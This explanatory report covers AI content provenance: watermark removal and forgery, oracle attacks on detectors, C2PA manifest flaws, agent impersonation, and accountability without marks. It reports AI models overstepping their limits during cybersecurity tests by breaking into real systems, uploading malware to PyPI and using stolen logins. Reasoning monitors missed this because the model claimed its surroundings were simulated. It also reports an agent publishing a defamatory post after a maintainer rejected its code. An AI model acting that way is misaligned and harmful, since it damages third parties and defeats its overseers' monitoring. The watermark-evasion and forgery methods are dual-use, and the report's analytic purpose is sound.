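People began offering removal tools within days of Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 that it would watermark Claude's text. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), which summarises a BleepingComputer report, describes several new web tools and a GitHub project that more than 4,500 users had starred, or bookmarked. Services that already promised to help people evade AI detectors also began offering removal, and some tools claimed to remove marks from OpenAI and Google as well.

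None of the sellers could show that their tools worked on Claude's watermark, because Anthropic hadn't released a detector. Many of the tools only deleted metadata or hidden characters, which may remove a manifest from a text file but leaves the watermark intact. Removing the watermark would take substantial rewriting, and at least one developer admitted that the rewriting part of the tool didn't work yet. SC Media also warns that installing software from strangers is a security risk when people can't check what it does.

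Customers could judge the results more easily in an earlier market for watermark removal. In October 2025, 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* reported that about half a dozen websites would remove the visible logo from videos made with OpenAI's Sora 2. The reporters tried three, and all of them worked. Anyone can see whether a logo is gone, but a person who pays to have the heat pump report cleaned can't check the result by looking, because the text looked unmarked to begin with.

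### Why a public detector helps both sides

A public detector would let the client find out whether Claude probably wrote the three paragraphs, but it would also let the person trying to hide this check whether their edits had worked. After someone replaces just a tenth of the words in a 400-token text, OpenAI's detector misses the watermark about a third of the time. The person can't tell whether their text is in that third unless they have access to the detector, which would let them keep editing until the result is negative.

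Tests by Harel-Canada and colleagues suggest how much it helps an attacker to see the watermark score. The score rises and falls during an attack, and an attacker who could see it would stop at the lowest point. That would have raised the average removal rate from 26% to 36%, before any check on quality. For KGW and the kind of edit that worked best against it, the rate would have risen from 57% to 89%.

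Young and colleagues call attempts to learn from a detector's answers "oracle attacks". Meta's two-key design for text could offer some protection, because the provider's private test might still find the mark after an attacker has edited the text until the public test finds nothing. Limiting repeated checks would also help, because an honest client needs to test a passage only once or twice, while an attacker may need to test dozens of versions. Attackers learn less from a plain yes or no than from an exact score, but honest users then have less information about how far to trust the result.

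Keeping the detector private also has drawbacks, because outsiders can't check the provider's error rates and people facing an accusation can't run the test themselves. Secrecy also doesn't prevent the attack in the theorem, which doesn't use the detector. The case for public access is fairly strong for images, because their marks are sturdier and many people need to check what they see. For text, the EU Code's temporary restriction of access to verified experts seems reasonable, as long as people accused because of a result can have an independent expert repeat the test.

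### Are text watermarks trivial to remove?

In July 2026, a month before Anthropic's announcement, Goedecke (2026) argued in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that the EU's marking rules require something text can't provide. A picture has enough visual noise to hide a pattern, but text has so little room for one that readers can notice almost any change. The watermark depends on word choice, so rewording the text removes it, and even a fairly weak model without a watermark can do this. Goedecke also expected that providers would have to offer free public detectors and might have to publish their methods so that different systems could work together.

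The evidence mostly supports the claim about rewording. Young and colleagues also consider all text watermarks vulnerable to paraphrasing. The prediction about detectors has been less accurate so far, since the EU Code currently lets providers restrict text detectors. "Always" also seems too strong, because the Adaptive watermark resisted repeated edits well. Rewording by hand takes work, and Goedecke concedes that the resulting text is no longer really AI-generated.

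One counterargument is that most people won't bother to remove a watermark. Many have no reason to hide that they used AI, and others won't know the text is watermarked or won't want to risk introducing mistakes by paraphrasing it. If 1,000 people passed off long AI texts as their own, 100 of them removed the watermark, and the detector found 80% of the rest, it would still catch 720 people. The GitHub stars show interest in removal, but not how many people have tried it or succeeded.

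But the people who take the trouble to remove a watermark are likely to be those with the most to gain, so a detector that catches 72% of all offenders might catch very few professional fraudsters. Text watermarks are therefore useful for estimating how much AI text is in circulation, filtering it out of training data, or catching a careless student. They are much less useful to the heat pump client, because the person the client is dealing with stands to profit from the report and has already decided to hide its source.

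## Can provenance be forged?

Forged provenance can do more harm than missing provenance because it leads people to blame a specific party. If a rival puts the watermark of the analyst's AI provider on a report full of invented figures, the provider has to show that its model didn't write the text, which is hard unless the provider keeps a copy of everything the model writes.

A forged mark can also discredit real content. A politician caught on video could add an AI mark to the recording and cite it as evidence that the scene never happened. Young and colleagues describe a rising trend of people using AI checkers' results to dismiss authentic content. Someone who did make a harmful image can also claim that somebody else forged the mark on it.

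Researchers calculate a detector's false-positive rate from ordinary unmarked content, whose makers weren't trying to fool the detector, so the rate doesn't measure the risk of forgery. A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of such content as marked may still accept most forgeries.

| How provenance becomes false | Example | What a checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| A legitimate signer makes a false statement | Charting software records that a person drew the chart | A valid signature |
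| Someone steals a signing key or exploits a faulty device | A camera signs a picture it didn't take | A valid signature, unless the checker knows the certificate has been revoked |
| Someone imitates a watermark | A rival's text carries a provider's pattern | A watermark |
| Someone alters content after marking | A growth forecast of 4% becomes 14% | A watermark, and a failed hash if there is a manifest |

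### The camera that signed an AI picture

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs with C2PA manifests. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would sign a picture taken with another camera that didn't support C2PA. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out that he did this without breaking the camera's cryptography. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

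Nikon then revoked the certificates it had issued, but this solved only part of the problem, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Cameras that already had a certificate could go on signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. Public checking tools also went on accepting the forged pictures because they didn't check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack made a tool run this check, his pictures failed. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check the default.

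Revoking the certificates also hurt honest photographers. Nikon told customers that the credentials on their existing pictures were no longer valid as proof of provenance. The company had little choice, because the same certificates had been used to sign both real and forged pictures. The flaw had existed since the feature's release, so even the oldest signatures couldn't be trusted.

Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. Nikon was also lucky that the person who found the flaw reported it. Someone who wanted to sell forged news photographs would have kept quiet, and nobody revokes a certificate without a reason to suspect it.

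### How often forged watermarks succeed

A watermark has no certificate to revoke. The provider can switch to a new key, but then every genuine mark made with the old key is in doubt too.

The table shows published results for forgers who didn't have the secret key. A text forgery counts as a success only if the detector accepts it and it passes an automatic test of quality or meaning. An image forgery only has to be accepted by the detector. KGW is the green-list watermark described earlier, and EWD, SWEET and Unigram are related designs. PF and PMark are distortion-free.

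| Watermark | What the forger had | Success rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW (text) | Answers from the marked model, with its token scores | 47–64% | Li and colleagues |
| KGW (text) | Samples of marked text | 0% | Li and colleagues |
| KGW (text) | Marked text written at the forger's request | 58% | Huang and colleagues |
| EWD, SWEET, Unigram (text) | The same | 52–57% | Huang and colleagues |
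| PF (text) | The same | 62% | Huang and colleagues |
| PMark (text) | The same | 36% | Huang and colleagues |
| Tree-Ring (image) | One marked image | 92–97% | *PP-Mark* |
| Gaussian Shading (image) | One marked image | 100% | *PP-Mark* |

*MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two forgery methods on four versions of KGW, with 100 texts each. The method that used token scores fooled the detector 98–100% of the time, but a third to a half of its texts failed the quality test. The method that used only samples of marked text almost never fooled the detector. This might suggest that a provider can prevent forgery by hiding its model's token scores.

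*RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that. Its forger had no access to token scores or a detector, yet succeeded more than half the time on five of six watermarks. The tests used 400 texts of 500 tokens for each watermark, and the forgery had to keep the original's meaning. Earlier methods had succeeded less than 10% of the time on PF, which made distortion-free watermarks look safer than green lists. The new method succeeded on PF 62% of the time with the model in the table and between 29% and 50% with four others, so the result depends heavily on the forger's model.

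*DITTO* (2025) reports that a detector for SynthID-Text recognised forged text about as reliably as genuine marked text. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. But a detector's acceptance rate can overstate how well a forgery method works, because accepted text may not have kept its meaning. When Huang and colleagues tried the same method on EWD, the detector accepted 94% of the texts, but only 56% had also kept their meaning. None of these studies tested Claude's own watermark or OpenAI's textGrain.

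*PP-Mark* (2026) tested whether a forger could copy a mark from one picture to another, using 100 pairs of pictures. The forger had the same image model as the provider, which probably made the job easier. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) describes forging a mark from a single picture without access to the watermarking system. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) argues that such forgeries always lose some quality, because transferring more of the mark distorts the picture more. That would limit forgers who need a flawless picture, but a distorted one may be enough to start a rumour.

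### Marks that survive too much

Gaussian Shading, which the forger copied every time, was among the hardest watermarks to remove in the tests by Abud and colleagues described earlier. Protection against removal is likely to conflict somewhat with protection against forgery, because a robust detector has to accept many altered versions of what the model produced. The more versions it accepts, the more likely it is to accept something the model would never have produced.

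A forger may not need to imitate a text watermark. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes "piggyback" attacks, in which someone changes a few words of watermarked text to alter its meaning or add hate speech. Because the watermark survives the edit, the provider gets the blame for the altered text.

The passage in the earlier green-list example has 200 tokens and a z-score of 4.24. If the analyst changes one number in the growth forecast, the edit disrupts the scores of at most four tokens, and z falls on average only to about 4.16. Correcting a spelling mistake would have the same effect, because the detector counts tokens and the forecast is only one of the 200.

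Some newer designs tie the watermark to the text's meaning, so that changing the meaning damages it but harmless rewording doesn't. This improves the trade-off, but someone still has to decide which edits count as changes in meaning. A language model would probably detect an added "not" but might not detect a forecast changed from 4% to 14%. So a client who cares about a particular number should compare it with the original report, whatever the detector finds.

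### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A signer with a sound key and a working device can also mislead people by leaving something out. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, from March 2026, describes an "Integrity Clash", in which a valid manifest presents a picture as a person's work while a watermark in the pixels identifies it as AI-generated. C2PA's specification doesn't require signers to disclose that AI made a picture, so the manifest still complies with it.

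The researchers generated 500 images and prepared seven versions of each, 3,500 in all. One version had neither a watermark nor a manifest, one had only a watermark, and one had a watermark and a manifest that disclosed the use of AI. The other four had a watermark and a manifest that recorded only an edit in a photo program. Three of those four had also gone through compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot before signing.

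All the misleading manifests passed the cryptographic checks, and the watermark survived in every picture. Even in the worst case, the decoder read 90% of the bits correctly, above the 75% the researchers required. They then submitted one picture to the public Content Credentials checking site. The site labeled it as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest, but as edited by a person, with no mention of AI, when it carried the misleading one.

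The proposed remedy is to read both signals and compare them:

| Valid manifest | AI watermark | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No evidence either way |
| No | Yes | AI-generated, but with no recorded history |
| Yes | No | Only the manifest to go on |
| Yes, and it discloses AI | Yes | The signals agree |
| Yes, but it doesn't disclose AI | Yes | The signals conflict |

This rule classified all 3,500 images correctly, including the 2,000 with conflicting signals. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had built each image to fit one row of the table and used only one, very robust watermark. A weaker watermark might have disappeared and left only the misleading manifest. They also signed the images with their own certificate, which the checking site flagged as unrecognised. They expect a trusted certificate to remove that warning, but didn't test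 one.

The study included no genuine photographs with signed manifests, where a false alarm would do the most harm. If a watermark detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 unmarked pictures, checking a million such photographs would produce about 1,000 false conflicts.

A conflict also doesn't show which signal is false. The signer may have hidden the use of AI, or someone may have put a forged watermark on a real photograph. Telling the client about the conflict would still be useful, as long as the checker doesn't declare the picture fake. The researchers also suggest requiring programs to check for existing watermarks before signing. That would catch conflicts earlier, but the programs would need access to other companies' detectors.

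### True labels that mislead

Provenance can mislead people even when everything it records is true. In one of the "reversal" attacks Young and colleagues describe, someone uses AI to make a trivial change to a real photograph. The editing tool correctly records that AI altered part of the picture. If a checker then reduces this record to an "AI" label, people have a reason to dismiss the whole photograph.

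Young and colleagues recommend showing which part of the picture changed and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original. Viewers could then judge whether the change matters. If AI had only recoloured the background of the heat pump chart, the client would see that the bars were the same. The researchers also ask social media platforms to let users download the full manifest, since a short label can't hold this much detail.

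Better display helps less in the opposite case, when someone uses a stolen certificate to sign an AI picture as a camera photograph. Even a careful checker shows the false statement as trustworthy until someone reports the theft and the list of trusted signers changes. Young and colleagues therefore want prompt updates to such lists, and certificates that accurately show how well each signer protects its key.

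A third attack changes the date in a photograph's unsigned metadata, for example to present an old disaster as a new one. The defence is to show unsigned details separately from signed ones or not at all. Young and colleagues worry that California's 2027 rules for platforms could work against this defence, because the provenance data that platforms must show may follow standards that have no signatures.

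This advice comes from working through scenarios. Young and colleagues leave user testing to later research, so it isn't yet clear how many people would look at a thumbnail before sharing the picture.

### Which defences work?

A rival could copy the watermark from an agent's chart onto a chart of invented figures. A client can detect this by comparing the chart with the manifest recovered through the watermark, which works only if the watermark contains an identifier. The forged chart's hash won't match the one in the manifest, but neither will the hash of a genuine screenshot, so the client would need a stored thumbnail to tell the two apart.

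Secure hardware makes it harder to steal a key or tamper with the program that writes the manifest. Young and colleagues explain that on most personal computers, the owner can modify any program, including that one. Phones are better protected because Android and iOS can detect tampering with the system and confirm that the expected program is running. For other devices, they recommend secure enclaves, which are isolated parts of a processor that can hold the key and assemble the manifest. But an enclave will sign any false material that reaches it, and Nikon's camera had a similar weakness. Designers therefore also need to protect the path from the sensor to the signature.

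Some researchers are trying to build watermarks that nobody can forge. *PP-Mark* proposes one that anyone can verify, and its detector accepted fewer than 1% of forgeries. That figure comes from a separate test of whether forgeries carried over between watermarks, so it isn't directly comparable with the 92–100% for Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. *SemBind* (2026) ties the mark to what the picture shows, so a mark copied onto a different scene should fail. It assumes a forger who can request marked pictures and knows how the watermark works but doesn't have the key. Both designs need independent testing.

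Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content*, want to prevent people from claiming pictures they didn't make. A timestamp or an added watermark can't do this alone, because anyone can be the first to stamp or mark somebody else's picture.

Their method uses the random noise from which a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts each picture. It works like this:

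1. The author registers a public identifier.
2. A public formula turns the identifier, the prompt, the model's settings and some random bits into a seed, which determines the starting noise.
3. The model generates the picture, and the author keeps a note of the inputs.
4. In a dispute, the author reveals those inputs. An adjudicator generates the picture again and measures how closely it resembles the disputed one.
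5. The adjudicator estimates how likely a picture from a random seed would be to match as closely.

An impostor can't work backwards from the finished picture to a seed that fits their own identifier, so they can only guess. In tests with two versions of Stable Diffusion, the estimated chance of success was at most 2⁻⁵⁰ per guess, or about one in a quadrillion, even for compressed pictures. A billion guesses would have only about a one-in-a-million chance. These probabilities are too small to check directly, so Lee and colleagues calculate them by assuming that similarity scores follow a well-behaved distribution, and they present evidence that the scores do. The security also depends on the formula's output being unpredictable.

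The method needs no secret that someone could steal, but the author has to control the seed, and many online image services may not allow that. It also wouldn't work for the heat pump chart, which came from a plotting script. And because it helps people prove that they made something, it wouldn't help a company prove that it didn't make a fake.

### People posing as agents

Most of these forgeries hide AI or blame it for somebody else's work. On Moltbook, a social network that opened on 28 January 2026 for AI agents only, people passed off their own writing as an agent's. Its most famous posts included manifestos against humanity and calls for spaces where people couldn't watch. Business Today (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review found a person had written one of these posts, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy shared. *AI or human?* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that another man said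 he had posed as an agent and written a viral manifesto about the end of the "age of humans". This is his own account, and he had an obvious interest in a good story.

People could easily pose as agents on Moltbook. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents and that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was AI. An exposed database also let outsiders take over any agent's account until Moltbook fixed it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people had bypassed the site's agent verification to run large spam campaigns.

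Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate human involvement from the timing of posts. Agents on Moltbook typically woke every few hours, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their average. An account that posts every four hours, give or take an hour, scores 0.25. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

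The timing is weaker evidence about individual accounts. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that very regular posting indicates automation but points out that an agent may post irregularly because another user mentioned it or its owner's laptop shut down. Li found that irregular accounts came back first after a 44-hour shutdown and treats this as confirmation. But every owner had to log their agent back in, so an early return may only show that the owner was paying attention. Li also found no link between an account's timing and promotional or other suspicious wording in its posts.

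Irregular timing also can't distinguish a person who wrote a post from one who told an agent to write it. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's view that even the posts bots wrote were "more puppetry than autonomy". A watermark could show that a model produced the words, but not whose idea the post was.

The analyst could use the same trick on a smaller scale by typing a misleading paragraph into the heat pump report and blaming the agent. The paragraph would have no watermark, but it would probably be too short for the missing watermark to prove anything. If the deployer had kept a signed copy of what the agent released, it would show that the paragraph was added later.

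## Who can be held to account once provenance is lost?

Suppose someone has removed every provenance mark from the heat pump report. The text has no detectable watermark, the chart has no manifest, and the commit names only a person. A client relies on the figures, orders too much stock and loses money. The client needs to know who is responsible for the report, which is a different question from whether an AI wrote it. Often the answer is easy, because the analyst's company sent the report and is accountable for it. Responsibility is much harder to establish when nobody knows who released the work, as with an anonymous blog post or a malicious software package. Investigators then depend on records that people and companies kept for other reasons.

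| Evidence | Who holds it | How long it lasts | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts and answers | The model's provider | Until the provider deletes them | Which account received a text, when, and what it asked for | The user may have pasted in text from elsewhere |
| Account and payment records | The provider, payment companies, email services | Depends on each company and the law | Who registered and paid, and roughly where they were | False names, hidden locations, shared or stolen accounts |
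| The agent's own logs | The deployer or its hosting company | Until the deployer deletes them | The agent's instructions and actions | A suspect may have edited or invented them |
| Repository and website logs | The sites the agent used | Public posts last until someone removes them | The time and order of actions | They identify an account, not the person behind it |
| Writing style | Anyone with a copy of the text | As long as the text exists | A resemblance to AI writing, or to a person's other writing | People can write like models, and editing hides a model's habits |

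Goonatilake and Ateniese found that removing provenance from a picture may leave traces, but those don't identify anyone either. The most informative records are often the easiest to delete, so an investigator should ask companies to preserve them before working out what they mean.

### Searching a provider's stored answers

A provider that keeps its models' answers can search them for a disputed passage. Even if the client has only three pasted paragraphs of the report, the provider can search for any distinctive run of words in them. If someone has reworded the paragraphs, software can compare their meaning with that of the stored answers. This may work where a watermark detector fails, because rewording destroys a watermark but leaves most of the meaning in place.

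It also produces false matches, because many people ask for similar things. Two analysts who request a summary of the same sales figures may get answers that differ only in wording. As with image fingerprints, the problem grows with the number of stored items.

A true match doesn't by itself prove that the model wrote the text. The analyst may have written the paragraphs and asked the model only to correct the spelling, which would be visible in the full conversation. If the text was online before the conversation, the model can't have been its original source.

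The client can't run this search alone. They have to guess which provider to ask, then persuade it to look or get a court order. The provider may have deleted the conversation by then, or may have promised a business customer never to store it.

### Judging text by its style

Companies such as Pangram sell detectors that don't depend on a watermark, so they work without a provider's key and can also be used on text from models that never watermarked their output. Anthropic explains that these detectors look for, among other things, habits of phrasing such as "this isn't X, it's Y" and frequent use of the word "quietly".

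A style detector's mistakes are harder to predict than a watermark detector's. Text written without the key matches a watermark's pattern only by chance, but plenty of people use the phrases a style detector looks for, and some pick them up from reading AI text. Models' phrasing also changes with each generation. An advertised error rate therefore applies to the models, languages and kinds of writing in the seller's test, and may not hold for a market report from a newer model.

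Outside a balanced test, only a third of the flags from the most precise of the agent-written commit detectors described earlier were right. A flag alone therefore can't justify accusing anyone. Even a correct flag wouldn't identify the deployer, since thousands of companies may use the same model.

### Break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which almost all the useful evidence was in the provider's own records. Claude models were doing exercises that required them to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

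In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's automatic defences removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's login details to get further into its systems. The account that uploaded the package used a free email address the model had registered for the purpose, so outsiders had little to connect it with Anthropic. The security firm Corgea (2026) identified a package that may be the same one, which tracking services had catalogued as malware weeks before Anthropic's disclosure. The match is unconfirmed, but if it is right, outsiders had found the malware without learning where it came from.

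Anthropic identified the source by searching its own stored transcripts. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. It found the three incidents within a day and notified the organisations on 27 July. By the time it published, Anthropic had managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything. They might never have learned what happened if Anthropic had deleted the transcripts or kept the findings to itself.

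The search was also incomplete, because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and the agent missed a batch. According to Anthropic, staff discovered the gap in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

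That result is reassuring but not conclusive, because automated reviewers can be misled. Anthropic tested a set of monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the PyPI incident, because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated this claim as true.

Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it reported that the models had believed they were in a simulation, but in September it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. The transcripts were much better evidence of what the models did than of why they did it.

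Identifying the responsible company was also unusually easy here, because Anthropic had developed and run the models, kept the transcripts and chosen to publish what it found. It is treating the fixes as its sole responsibility, although Irregular built the test environments. Because Anthropic was investigating itself, it has also given METR access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation. An ordinary company whose agent caused harm would be unlikely to do as much for the victims.

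### What ChatGPT accounts revealed

Account records can expose an operation even when people did most of the writing and a watermark detector would find nothing in their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the centre's published material appeared to be original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

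The operators exposed themselves by using ChatGPT for office work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they used it mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them creating campaign content. The accounts linked the centre to a fake persona called "Mia Clark". *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) adds that the reports provided information about campaigns not previously attributed to Russia.

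People reporting to a superior have a reason to exaggerate their success, so their claims need checking. Some of the false stories spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials, which are better evidence of their reach than the operators' own account.

The records were less useful for identifying individuals. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the operators connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. They wrote mostly in Russian, and OpenAI saw signs of a link to a known Russian organisation, but it didn't attribute the campaign to a specific group. The Iranian operators used seven fake journalist identities to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, and OpenAI didn't name any person or organisation behind them. It banned the accounts and passed information to the authorities, but banned operators can still open new accounts or switch to another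 provider.

In an earlier case, an investigation into AI-generated social media posts uncovered a much larger operation around a fake institute in Israel, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website had been copied from elsewhere, and that OpenAI's models hadn't generated the site's content.

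Each provider sees only what happens on its own service. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI linked an operation it had stopped the year before to one Anthropic had exposed, and credited Anthropic's published report for the connection. Outsiders also have to rely on such reports, because they can't examine the accounts themselves.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

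In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires that a person who understands the code be involved. The agent then published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the agent had researched his past contributions and presented invented details as fact.

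The use of AI was fairly obvious. Willison (2026) noticed that the account's profile contained crustacean emoji associated with OpenClaw, a free program for running agents. But people can run OpenClaw on their own computers without registering, so knowing which program was used didn't reveal the owner.

GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, had a public record of the agent's activity. Shambaugh used it to show that the post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch in which the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night. The regular activity is good evidence of automation, but the operator could still have sent an instruction at any point. Shambaugh also looked for a daily rhythm as a clue to the operator, but the rhythm probably reflected when American users were awake, because the agent was often replying to other people.

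The operator then posted an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. They said they hadn't ordered the attack or read the post before it was published, and usually sent the agent only short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". They also said the agent had switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything it did.

| Question | Evidence | What stayed unknown |
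|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agent? | A statement on the agent's own blog | The operator's name |
| Did the operator order the attack? | The operator's denial and the timing of public activity | The private messages between operator and agent |
| Who wrote the agent's combative personality file? | Two nearly matching copies, partly in a human-sounding style | Which lines the operator wrote and which the agent added |

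Shambaugh, whom the post attacked, estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These odds are his personal judgement, though he set out the evidence for each possibility carefully. Part of that evidence was stylistic. The agent's posts had the headings and dashes typical of AI writing, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. This suggests two different writers, but it doesn't show whether one gave the other orders.

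The missing messages may never surface. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that no one has explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. He had also found clues to the operator's location but didn't publish them because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

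### Who is responsible without a mark?

Accountability worked in one part of the same affair. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the attack in an article with quotes attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. This didn't require a watermark, because readers could see which site and which reporter had published the article.

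Many legal duties also don't depend on a label. A company that promises a client accurate figures or confidentiality can break that promise whether or not the file has one. The deployer's duties under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, described earlier, still apply if a provider's watermark is lost. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises that one-to-one messages to clients don't automatically fall under the Act's public-interest topics, but that public reports on financial or economic developments deserve a closer look. So the analyst's company might have to disclose its use of AI if it put the heat pump report on its website, even though it had no clear duty to do so in an email.

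An agent can't be sued, because it has no legal standing. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent goes beyond what it was asked to do. Ordinary law still applies to the people and companies around the agent, but it's uncertain how a court would divide the blame among them. MJ Rathbun's personality file contained the line "Don't stand down", but the operator claimed not to know when it appeared, and the agent may have added it itself. There is no known instruction to attack anyone. A court might find the operator careless for leaving the agent largely unsupervised but not find intent to harm, which some legal claims require.

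Record-keeping rules could help to settle such questions, but they cover only some agents. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to log events automatically. Article 26 requires deployers of these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Brömme cautions that whether these provisions apply depends on the system's purpose and classification and on transitional rules. The two articles probably wouldn't cover an agent that writes market reports or a hobbyist's coding agent.

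The six-month legal minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. Anthropic found its fourth incident about seven months after it happened. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have had no record of the incident left to search.

### Proving who ran the agent

A person who brings a legal claim usually has to prove who caused the harm. For an unmarked report from an unknown sender, that means linking the text to an account, the account to a deployer, the deployer to a particular agent, and the agent's action to someone's instruction or carelessness. If each of the four links is 85% certain and they are independent, the chain is only about 52% certain. At 80% each, it is about 41% certain, which would not meet a "more likely than not" standard.

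The chain from an output to whoever is responsible for it can break at the account if several agents share one key, or at the instruction if a server has been deleted. The signed output records described earlier would make some of the links much stronger, but only if the deployer had created them.

Shambaugh suggested that anyone claiming to own MJ Rathbun send him a unique code, then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. This would show that the person controlled the account that day, but not who had controlled it when the attack appeared or what they had told the agent to do.

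Under the usual rule, a deployer can benefit from keeping poor records. Lawmakers could reverse the burden of proof, so that once account evidence pointed to a company, the company would have to show that its agent wasn't responsible. But a company whose key had been stolen, or whose name a forger had used, would then have to prove that it hadn't done something. Reversing the burden seems fair only where the company had a legal duty to keep logs and didn't. It also wouldn't help against an operator nobody can find.

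### Open-weight models on private computers

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case because an investigation may have no provider to turn to. A text watermark depends on the software that chooses each word, and people who run the model themselves can use software that doesn't add one. They don't need an account with a provider, and no provider stores their prompts. The only logs may be on their own computer, where they can delete them.

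Shambaugh warned that no central company can switch off agents like MJ Rathbun, which use a mix of commercial and open models and run on free software already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. In his case, an investigator could in principle have asked the providers whose models the agent used. The case would have been harder if the agent had run on a single open-weight model at home, because there would have been no provider to ask.

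Some malicious users already look beyond the large providers. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes people involved in phishing and malware who asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. If they ran such a model privately, OpenAI would see only the planning they did in ChatGPT.

Even then, an output usually has to pass through someone else's service before it can do harm. The operator needs an email account, a web host or a code repository, and may have to pay for one. The companies that provide these services have records that don't depend on which model wrote the text. If the analyst had used an open-weight model in the office, the client would still know which company sent the heat pump report. But someone who posted a false version through disposable accounts and a VPN might leave no clue except writing style,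 which is rarely enough to identify a person.

### Marking outputs or logging agents?

A client can learn from a watermark that a provider's model was probably involved, and the watermark doesn't record anything about the user. Logs are far more useful for assigning blame because they can show which deployer ran the agent and what it was told to do, but they require someone to keep records about many people who have done nothing wrong.

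OpenAI could expose the Russian campaign because it could examine what the operators had typed into ChatGPT. The same access could reveal a journalist's unpublished story or a dissident's plans. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts covered mainly its own tests and training, but it shows that AI can now search more records than any team of people could read. A government with the power to demand customers' conversations could search them in the same way.

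Brömme acknowledges that recording more of an agent's work makes it easier to reconstruct an incident but may conflict with privacy and deletion rules. Even publishing hashes to prove that nobody has altered the logs can reveal when an organisation was active. Publishing them in batches reveals less but makes the times less precise.

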